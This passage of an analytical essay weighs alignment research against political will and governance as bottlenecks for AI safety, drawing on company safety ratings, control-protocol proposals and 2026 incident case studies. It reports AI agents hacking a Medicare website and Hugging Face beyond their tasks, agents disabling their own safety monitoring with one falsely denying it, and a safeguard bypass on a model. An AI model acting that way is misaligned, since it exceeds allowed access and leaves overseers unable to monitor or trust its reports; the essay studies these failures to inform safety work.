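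The same test applies to a proposal, made in a comment on Dickens's essay, to write many stories in which AI behaves well so that future models learn from them. This is an attractive extra layer because it would need few resources and would not interfere with other safeguards. But it depends on models generalising well from their training data, so it might fail in the same circumstances as most of the techniques that Dung and Mai examined.

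Trying one route can also damage another. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads governments to ban advanced AI, after which research funding disappears. If somebody builds a powerful system anyway, people will have only outdated methods for controlling it. In this case, a failed ban is worse than no ban. Governments could reduce the danger by continuing to fund safety research during a ban, but they would have to plan for this when introducing the ban.

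Most technical routes also depend on developers' willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If three independent techniques each have an even chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. But if there is only a 40% chance that developers will accept the sacrifices needed to use any of them, the chance of success falls to 35%. Raising the chance that developers accept by one percentage point would then add 0.875 points to the chance of success, while raising one technique's chance of working by a point would add only 0.1.

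Adding a fourth technique as good as the others would raise the chance of success from 35% to 37.5%. Adding an independent route that doesn't need developers to pay willingly would instead raise it to 48%, even if that route had only a 20% chance of working.

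## Whether developers apply the safety techniques they have

After researchers show that a safety technique works, developers still have to adopt it. Adoption requires managers who accept the cost, engineers who keep the technique running, and a market where using it doesn't put the company at a disadvantage. If developers leave most existing techniques unused, inventing another may add little, and adoption is a tighter bottleneck than research.

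The ratings site AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Anthropic 68% that July for boosting safety research, but 3% for preventing scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developer. Google DeepMind scored 56% and 8%, and OpenAI 37% and 2%. The two categories are only loosely comparable, because each has its own standard and nobody yet has a reliable method against scheming. But the scores suggest that a company can be a leading producer of safety research without being well protected by it.

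### Lowering the tax and paying it

Paul Christiano describes two ways to deal with the safety tax, which is what developers give up to make a system safe. Researchers can reduce it, either by making safe methods more competitive or by making the systems developers already want to build easier to align. People can also get developers to accept it, either by persuading them one at a time or by arranging an agreement among all of them.

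Suppose five developers will accept extra costs of up to 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 15% to make a system safe. Only one will use a method that costs 10%. Halving the cost would bring in two more, and so would doubling every developer's willingness to pay. A lower cost appeals even to developers who care little about the danger, but it helps only with that method. Greater willingness to pay helps with every method, but only at companies whose leaders have been persuaded. Either way, two developers still refuse, which is a serious problem if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. To include them, researchers would have to cut the cost to 2%, or a government would have to require them to use the method.

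The history of company safety policies shows how much developers' choices depend on what a safety measure requires them to give up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers state in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. Publishing a policy demands little of a developer, but Anthropic's original policy also contained a demanding promise, to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

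Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says that the risks to society depend on many developers. The easier part of METR's idea spread to a dozen companies in about two years, while the company that first made the harder promise has weakened it. Technical research can do little to reduce the disadvantage of pausing, because it comes from the delay itself, but an agreement that also binds competitors can reduce it.

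### Outside testing, from paper to practice

Outside testing lets independent experts examine a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies before its release and report what they find. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how they do this. Four of the five that replied had commissioned outside tests of their best public model, and the Chinese company Z.ai had not. Adoption is fairly wide among the companies that replied, but outside testing can still fail at several points.

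One obstacle to testing is cost. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and OpenAI gives its testers free use of its models for the work. Tests that reveal more also require riskier access. OpenAI let testers use a version of its model that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a version shows what a thief or a determined user might get out of the model, so the company has to guard it closely.

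Testing also causes delay. The longest that OpenAI gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, which is little time to discover what a new model can do but enough for a rival two weeks behind to catch up. OpenAI's outside tests also finished only after staff across the company were using the model. Tests on that schedule can protect the public, but they would come too late to stop a model from sabotaging work inside the company.

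Sometimes a developer is willing to have its model tested, but the testers are short of staff. METR had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR lacked capacity and had already begun a longer-term pilot project with the company. Persuading OpenAI to care more about safety would not have solved this, but training more testers might have.

Somebody then has to act on the test results. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached safety threshold to release decisions. If nobody is responsible for that decision, a company can run an excellent test and still release a model that fails it.

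The last obstacle is that outsiders may not be able to check how the company responded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own reports include about testers' findings. This doesn't always distort the findings. METR published its own account of one test and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. But the reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. A technique with an 80% chance of passing each of these five obstacles would pass all of them about a third of the time.

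Developers can fail to apply even a safety technique that takes little effort. They can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but a model might learn to hide its intentions if training rewards or penalises that reasoning. OpenAI has urged developers not to train models this way, but in 2026 it reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm. OpenAI already accepted the rule and could follow it with little effort, so the failure was in checking that its training complied.

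### Segerie's argument

Segerie, whose 2026 essay on political will cites the February summit survey, thinks the failure to apply known measures is now the main problem. In his view, companies know of many good practices they don't follow. Competition discourages them from adopting these voluntarily, so governments have to require them. Governments won't do so until the people in charge believe the danger is real, and many have hardly considered it. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums have not reached even the first stage of taking it seriously. He would therefore put more effort into persuading the hundred to a thousand people whose beliefs will determine what governments do.

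He discloses that he runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

Segerie points out that the American government still doesn't require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, a relatively cheap defence that experts have long recommended and that the government's own AI Action Plan mentions. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of how much political will could reduce the risk, though Greenblatt has since lowered them.

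In ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, the best company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored 59%. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris as saying that people now know of about 40 measures that don't seem hard and would probably remove much of the problem. But Shlegeris said he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for.

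The original remark, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, was about AI systems "capable of obsoleting AGI researchers". Segerie quotes a version without that limit, though he agrees that the 40 measures might not be enough for superintelligence. Completing all 40 can also be hard even if each one is easy. A company with an independent 95% chance of completing each measure would have only about a 13% chance of completing them all.

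Some safety measures that developers have not adopted are certainly easy to adopt and require no research. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk.

### What company ratings measure

SaferAI has published a fuller study than the ratings Segerie cites. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score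 54%. These newer figures don't change Segerie's comparison much.

The results support his view more strongly on risk governance than on risk analysis. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median score is 20%, and the best practices from all twelve policies combined would earn 75%. The median company could therefore gain about 69% of its missing points by copying others. On risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, the median is 17% and the combined best is 39%, so copying would gain only about 27% of the missing points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the practices needed to analyse AI risk may still be in development.

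Companies could meet some of the points that all twelve missed without discovering anything new. For example, none of them commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, although they could commit to looking. But Stelling and colleagues also found the policies' measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped, with most companies describing open research questions instead of safeguards. The study is therefore good evidence that failure to adopt known practices limits how well companies govern themselves, but much weaker evidence that this failure, rather than a lack of techniques, limits alignment.

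These scores also rate companies' written policies, so a careless company with a detailed policy scores better than a careful company with a vague one. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without publishing the standard report on it. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own policies. The fines should encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

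The Future of Life Institute uses broader evidence. Its reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in 2026, drawing on public documents, survey answers, test results and news reports. They still had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, and they couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. The table compares the three sets of ratings. The institute's scale runs from 0 to 4.3.

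| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | not rated | not rated |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |
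| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | not rated | 1% |

The average of the institute's scores for these seven companies rose from 1.40 to 1.47 in a year, but the institute also changed some of its indicators, so such a small rise is weak evidence that the companies improved. Scores also depend heavily on the method. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which gives credit for firm written commitments, but far behind it on AI Lab Watch, which covers more than policies.

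Two ratings from December 2026 test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get past refusals. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

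Large differences between models suggest that some developers use techniques that others don't, although the better techniques may be secret and so unavailable to the others. Behavioural tests are a useful check on documents, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The tests also can't show whether a company protects its weights or who could stop a dangerous release.

### Ten people on the inside

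If companies won't do much for safety, researchers can design techniques that require very little from them. Shlegeris considers this approach in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), which describes four situations a developer might be in.

In the most cautious scenario, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems will escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safeguards. In the second, the developer is reasonable but in too much of a hurry to apply safeguards carefully. In the third, it is rushed, bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the fourth, a war for survival, one side would find defeat as bad as an AI takeover, so it accepts far greater risks from its own AI.

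Shlegeris focuses on a version of the third situation in which ten employees worry about catastrophic misalignment at a company that talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously. The ten are free to try things, as staff at start-ups often are, but only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also can't make their colleagues' work harder, because the colleagues would remove them.

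This changes which research is worth doing. The ten can't use a technique that requires the whole company to retrain its models differently, however well it works, but they could use a complicated monitoring system if their own team handled all the complexity. There will also be far more worried people outside the company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to build techniques that the ten can adopt. If a reckless company is clearly in the lead, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own models.

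Several readers thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, wrote that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting everyone else's work, since even getting information means bothering another team. The reader made a partial exception for after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own use of its models. The same reader guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power, or perhaps 1% if they were unusually well chosen. Another pointed out that the company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important project into a small group that the ten can't see. A third suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching attempts to get around its safeguards, which a company might want even if it didn't care about catastrophe.

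Relying on techniques that are easy to apply is also risky, because the ones Dung and Mai examined shared a weakness. They did not examine monitoring, which might fail for other reasons, and that is a point in favour of Shlegeris's emphasis on it.

### Would the known measures be enough?

Critics of Segerie doubt that existing practices would remove most of the risk even if companies adopted them all. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Segerie grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He claims only that cheap, known measures would greatly reduce the risk from present and near-future systems, and that people would find out whether those measures are enough by applying them.

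His answer is convincing for measures that produce evidence, such as tests, incident reports and monitoring. If companies don't use them, nobody will notice when current methods begin to fail. His answer is less convincing for the failures that worry Yudkowsky, which might appear only in stronger systems. A company could apply every known measure, see nothing wrong and still be unprepared for those failures. Researchers would have to study them in advance.

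Another reply is that better research makes safety techniques less burdensome to apply, so developers need less political will to use them. Segerie partly agrees. The research he would fund includes a shared library of ready-made safety techniques that Mistral or Chinese companies could adopt easily. Research can also create political will by demonstrating dangerous behaviour. Segerie wants more experiments of this kind and uses one such study in all his presentations to policymakers.

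Governments can also make it expensive to skip safety measures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in making developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they weren't careless. Each company would then have a reason to find the right techniques, so officials wouldn't have to choose them. Kahn warns that the approach might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Strict liability would also do little to deter a catastrophe that left nobody to sue or cost more than any company could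 pay.

### A different bottleneck or a shared cause

Segerie claims that political will is the binding constraint for now. He deliberately writes about the "current" bottleneck and calls some research essential, so his claim is compatible with the many-conditions model. A strict single-bottleneck model with political will in place of alignment would instead imply that research adds almost nothing until political will improves.

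Unlike alignment, political will also affects several conditions at once in that model, because leaders who accept the need for sacrifices are more likely to adopt safety techniques, pay for security and make agreements with rivals. If greater political will added ten percentage points each to adoption and coordination and five to security in the earlier four-condition chain, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.072 to about 0.107. Alignment alone would have to improve from 0.30 to about 0.45 to have the same effect.

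But if political will made the other three conditions certain, the overall chance would still be only 0.3, unless researchers used the extra time and money to make progress on alignment. Segerie's argument depends most on research here.

The evidence from companies supports his first claim, that developers leave known measures unused, much better than his conclusion that persuading officials is the best use of extra effort. Officials who accept the danger may still require the wrong measures, and companies may follow a rule without reducing the risk. Fixing some failures, such as METR's shortage of staff and OpenAI's accidental grading, requires more skilled people and better checking as well as political will.

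Segerie expects political will to become even more of a bottleneck as AI takes over research, because AI can produce ideas faster but can't make people agree. This is plausible for research whose results are easy to check. For alignment research, it depends on whether people can trust the AI doing the work. If they can't, automation could produce many papers without making alignment less of a bottleneck.

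## Incidents and government interventions as case evidence

Ratings mostly describe what developers have promised or prepared. When something goes wrong, outsiders can also see which safeguards worked, how long the problem went unnoticed, and how governments could respond. Five cases between November 2023 and November 2026 involved different conditions for a safe transition. For each, the table covers what failed, whether better alignment alone would have prevented it, and whether better governance or security would have. Security here includes containing AI agents within their test environments as well as keeping intruders out.

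| Case | What failed | Would better alignment alone have prevented it? | Would better governance or security alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026: an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare website, and the government learned of it in September | Alignment, security, governance | Yes | Security, yes. Governance could only have shortened the delay |
| October 2026: OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring | Alignment, security | Yes | Security, yes |
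| June 2026: the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models | Governance, and perhaps safeguards against misuse | No | Governance, probably |
| November 2026: many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly thought it unsafe to release their strongest models | Alignment | Yes | No, though both could limit the harm |
| November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, who returned within days | Governance | No | Governance, probably |

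Within a single incident, any one of several safeguards is often enough. Either a better-behaved agent or a sealed test environment would have prevented the Medicare breach. But preventing all five cases would have required progress on both alignment and governance, because better alignment would not have helped with the withdrawal or the board dispute, and laws and security measures do not make a dangerous model safe to release.

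Counting the answers in each column would be a mistake, since the totals depend on which cases someone picks. Adding a few more cases of rogue agents would make alignment and security look more important, and adding a few more boardroom disputes would do the same for governance.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal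 program files and created a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, so it was misaligned even in the narrow sense of not doing what its designers intended. But it also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If those safeguards would have stopped it, the breach was partly a failure of adoption, because OpenAI already had the technique it needed and had not applied it to its internal runs.

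The agent's first attempt shows the limits of protecting one target at a time. After the health institute kept it out, the agent moved on to another agency. If an agent tries ten websites and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping it out, there is a 65% chance that it will get into at least one. Restricting what the agent can reach protects all ten at once, including those whose owners have never thought about AI.

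Governance failed after the break-in, because OpenAI found the breach only after another incident, which it disclosed in July. In that incident, a combination of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that this happened during internal experiments on what the models could do. OpenAI then reviewed billions of past training and test runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare case by August 12.

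OpenAI first told the Australian government about the breach on September 10, 83 days after it happened, by emailing Services Australia at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed on September 15 that the website had a flaw. The Prime Minister's office learned of it on September 19, 92 days after the breach. A strict reporting rule could not have prevented the break-in, but the flaw remained in place all that time, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

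*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports possible breaches of three other government systems. OpenAI apologised. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the breach as a new kind of cyber incident and offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such cases. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on October 6, when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon appeared before Australian lawmakers, the company conceded that it had botched its response.

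### Agents that weakened their monitoring

Two weeks after that hearing, OpenAI published an account of two agents that had interfered with its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched old conversations, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user it had not done so.

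Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, and both treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggests that this might be "benign" over-persistence (roughly, continuing a task after the agent should have stopped), but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial fits that suggestion less well, but it doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive, because an agent that had lost track of its own changes might say the same thing.

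OpenAI could have prevented both incidents without understanding the agents' motives, by keeping the monitor's settings where no agent could change them. Companies similarly tend to stop staff from editing the records that auditors use to check their work. OpenAI is now making its monitoring harder to disable while it investigates the cause. In these two cases, security is an alternative to alignment. But it would not make an agent more honest about its other work, and people who rely on the agent's reports need that honesty too.

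Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not rank these incidents among its most severe. That is reasonable if severity means damage. But monitoring is supposed to be a separate layer that works when alignment fails, and here the misbehaving agents weakened it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct. If misbehaving agents disable it half the time, it catches only 45%, and a company that measured its accuracy in tests would still believe it catches 90%.

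### What disclosed incidents leave out

These cases show that alignment, security and governance can each fail outside a laboratory, but not how often they do. Companies can disclose only the incidents they notice, and they may choose not to disclose those. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after reviewing billions of runs, and a company that never did such a review would have had nothing to report.

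A company's list of incidents can be long because the company is careful to detect and publish them. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, detects 80% of them and publishes all it detects. Another has 100, detects 20% and publishes half of those. The public sees 16 incidents at the first company and 10 at the second, though the second actually had five times as many incidents. OpenAI found several more hacks after the one on Hugging Face, possibly because it had started looking for them.

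Public disclosures also tend to leave out successful defences. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out, but the public knows this only because the same agent later succeeded elsewhere. If most attempts fail and nobody reports the failures, a list of breaches makes security look worse than it is.

Even a reliable count of hacks would need a denominator. If one run in a hundred million ended in a hack, a developer could correctly call the behaviour extremely rare, yet a billion runs would produce about ten hacks. Most runs give an agent no opportunity to hack anything, so the rate among runs that do could be far higher.

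It is harder to judge whether small incidents predict a catastrophe. The Medicare agent went past a limit because doing so helped with its task, and Bensinger expects powerful systems pursuing ambitious plans to do the same on a larger scale. A more capable agent with the same habit could do much more damage. But the Medicare agent left traces that OpenAI could find weeks later, and there is no sign that it was pursuing anything beyond the data. Developers can study and correct failures like this one. The incidents are good evidence that today's training does not reliably make agents respect limits, but much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take over. A year without incidents would not rule out a treacherous turn, either.

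### Two models withdrawn in one evening

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

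Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the order look mistaken. The company wrote that the letter gave no details of the danger. From what officials told it, Anthropic understood that somebody had got around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. It replied that other public models could do the same and that people defending computer systems use this ability every day.

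Better alignment would not have helped much. Someone who asks a model to find flaws may want to repair them or exploit them, and the request can look the same either way. An obedient model helps in both cases, and even a model with excellent values often couldn't tell which requests to refuse.

Anthropic had expected some of its safeguards to fail. It had tried to make any method of getting past them either narrow or very difficult to find, and relied on monitoring to catch the rest. This plan allowed for a narrow bypass, but the government treated one as a reason to withdraw the model, though it had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Both sides had plenty of test results but no agreed rule for how serious a weakness had to be before a model was withdrawn.

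The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also trained new filters to block the reported technique. CyberScoop reports that these should work 99.9% of the time and that a federal testing centre had tried to defeat them. The company expects the filters to block harmless coding requests more often too.

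A targeted fix therefore took less than three weeks. A process that gave Anthropic the evidence and a deadline might have produced the same fix without cutting off hundreds of millions of people. Defenders of the order could answer that the shutdown made Anthropic hurry, and that officials who believe a model is dangerous shouldn't have to wait for the company's reply. Their case is weaker because the order did not fit the danger. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to repair them. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the same weakness.

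The case bears on Segerie's claim that political will is the bottleneck. In June the government had the will to stop a leading company from distributing its best models and the legal power to do so within hours, but it had no published way of deciding when a model is too dangerous. Work on measuring dangerous abilities might have supplied one, but more political will would not have.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

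On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies have models far more powerful than their released ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

This case gives the most support of the five to putting alignment first. These two companies received the Future of Life Institute's highest ratings, so if they can't control their strongest models, applying known practices more widely would probably not be enough. Good governance could prevent such a model's release, and good security could prevent its theft, but neither would make it safe to use.

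The evidence is second-hand, though. Axios reported what "many" employees believe, without giving a number or the test results. Employees may also mean different things by "safe". One could oppose releasing a model because they think it would help terrorists, and another because they think it would escape, but only the second fear is about alignment in the narrow sense.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's incidents support this. The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face hack both began in internal training or testing, and the monitoring failures happened during internal coding work. Withholding a model from release prevents outsiders from misusing it but does little to reduce the danger from the model itself. If the company keeps using the model to build its successor,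 that danger may grow without anyone outside the company knowing.

### The OpenAI board dispute

In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

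OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had reviewed the board's decision to fire Sam Altman and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though people often remember the dispute as a fight over safety. No AI system malfunctioned, so better alignment would have changed nothing. The dispute matters here because it tested whether a board with the legal power to overrule a company's leader could make its decision last. If the directors had explained their reasons and won over staff and investors beforehand, the decision might have lasted.

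The export controls were a more effective way to stop a company than OpenAI's board, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. OpenAI's directors depended on employees who could leave and an investor ready to hire them. This difference matters for any plan that relies on a board or safety committee to keep a dangerous model from being used, because that body would be asking colleagues to give up revenue, and perhaps a lead over rivals, over a danger that may not be visible yet.

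### How quickly governments have moved

Governments responded to AI much faster in 2026 than a three-year treaty negotiation would suggest, but their quickest measures tended to be voluntary or lack clear rules.

| Measure | Speed | Binding? | Published rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawal within hours, and controls lifted after 18 days | Yes | None specific to AI models |
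| White House Accord | 93 days from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors | No | Minimum standards due a month after that deadline |
| European investigations | About five months from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack to the earliest planned start | Yes | Yes, in the AI Act |
| Australian AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | It would be | Not yet |

Before the United States acted against Anthropic, an executive order in early June had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and sought to avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts. The export controls came within a week of these criticisms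 and showed how much the government could compel without a mandatory framework.

Officials have also intervened without a formal order, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The framework was still unpublished in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share their models with other governments. Uncertainty about sharing could hinder coordination, since allies can't help test a model they aren't allowed to see.

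The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is more open about its aims. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Still, almost no company had independent review before, so six companies adopting it in about three months would be fast progress if they keep their promise.

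European officials have stronger legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Bloomberg story that Reuters carried on December 4, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems.

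The Commission can move within months of an incident only because it proposed the AI Act in 2021. American officials could act in an evening because Congress had passed export control laws long before Fable 5 existed. Australia, which had no dedicated AI safety law when the agent broke into its Medicare website, has to write one first. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for preparing early, even when nobody can predict the incident.

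A law written in advance can also fail to cover the incident that eventually happens. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could punish a provider for a dangerous product but not for an agent that escapes before the product exists. The hacks began with such an escape. The Accord's standards for internal controls could cover that gap, but the companies subject to them agreed to them voluntarily.

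## Scenario studies of how the constraint moves between stages

The most dangerous parts of the AI transition have not happened, so researchers study them by writing scenarios. They pick a starting point and work forward, asking at each step who would act, what those people would want, and what they would need to have ready.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging strategies across several plausible futures, because neither AI experts nor forecasters can predict AI reliably. Scenarios can also test a single proposal. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. For example, if the proposal is that the United States and China both slow down, anyone writing out the next three years has to explain how each side would know that the other had slowed, who would inspect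 the data centres, and how long the inspection equipment would take to build. The slowdown would therefore depend on work that has to start years earlier.

Scenarios are good at exposing such dependencies, but they can't show how likely any outcome is, because their writers choose which stories to tell. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six uncertainties into five stories, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. If three of five such stories ended in disaster, that wouldn't mean disaster had a 60% chance.

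### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible responses to misalignment by how much political will each requires. Political will matters mainly because it allows more time for safety work before a handoff, when people entrust AI systems with building or aligning the next, stronger systems.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets | How it proceeds |
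|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | One to three years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, from the company's own lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power | Getting useful research out of AI and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
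| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | Trying to create political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. Following Plan A instead of Plan D would remove 84% of the risk on his original figures, or 58% on the revised figure if the Plan D estimate stays the same.

That is still a large reduction, so the revision doesn't overturn Segerie's argument that political will is the current bottleneck. But under the revision, ten years of well-supported work would still leave nearly a one in five chance of takeover, so alignment could be the bottleneck even in the most cooperative of these scenarios.

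As in the earlier example of the competent world, the gap between the plans probably overstates what persuasion could achieve, because governments able to agree on Plan A would also tend to enforce safety rules better. The estimates also leave out the risk that people use obedient AI to seize power.

Despite the low risk under Plan A, Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. A hypothetical example shows how this can make sense. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, cutting the risk under it by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points. Moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points, or by 0.26 on the revised figure. A company's safety team might find it much easier to cut the risk under Plan D than to make Plan A more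 likely.

### AI 2040: Plan A

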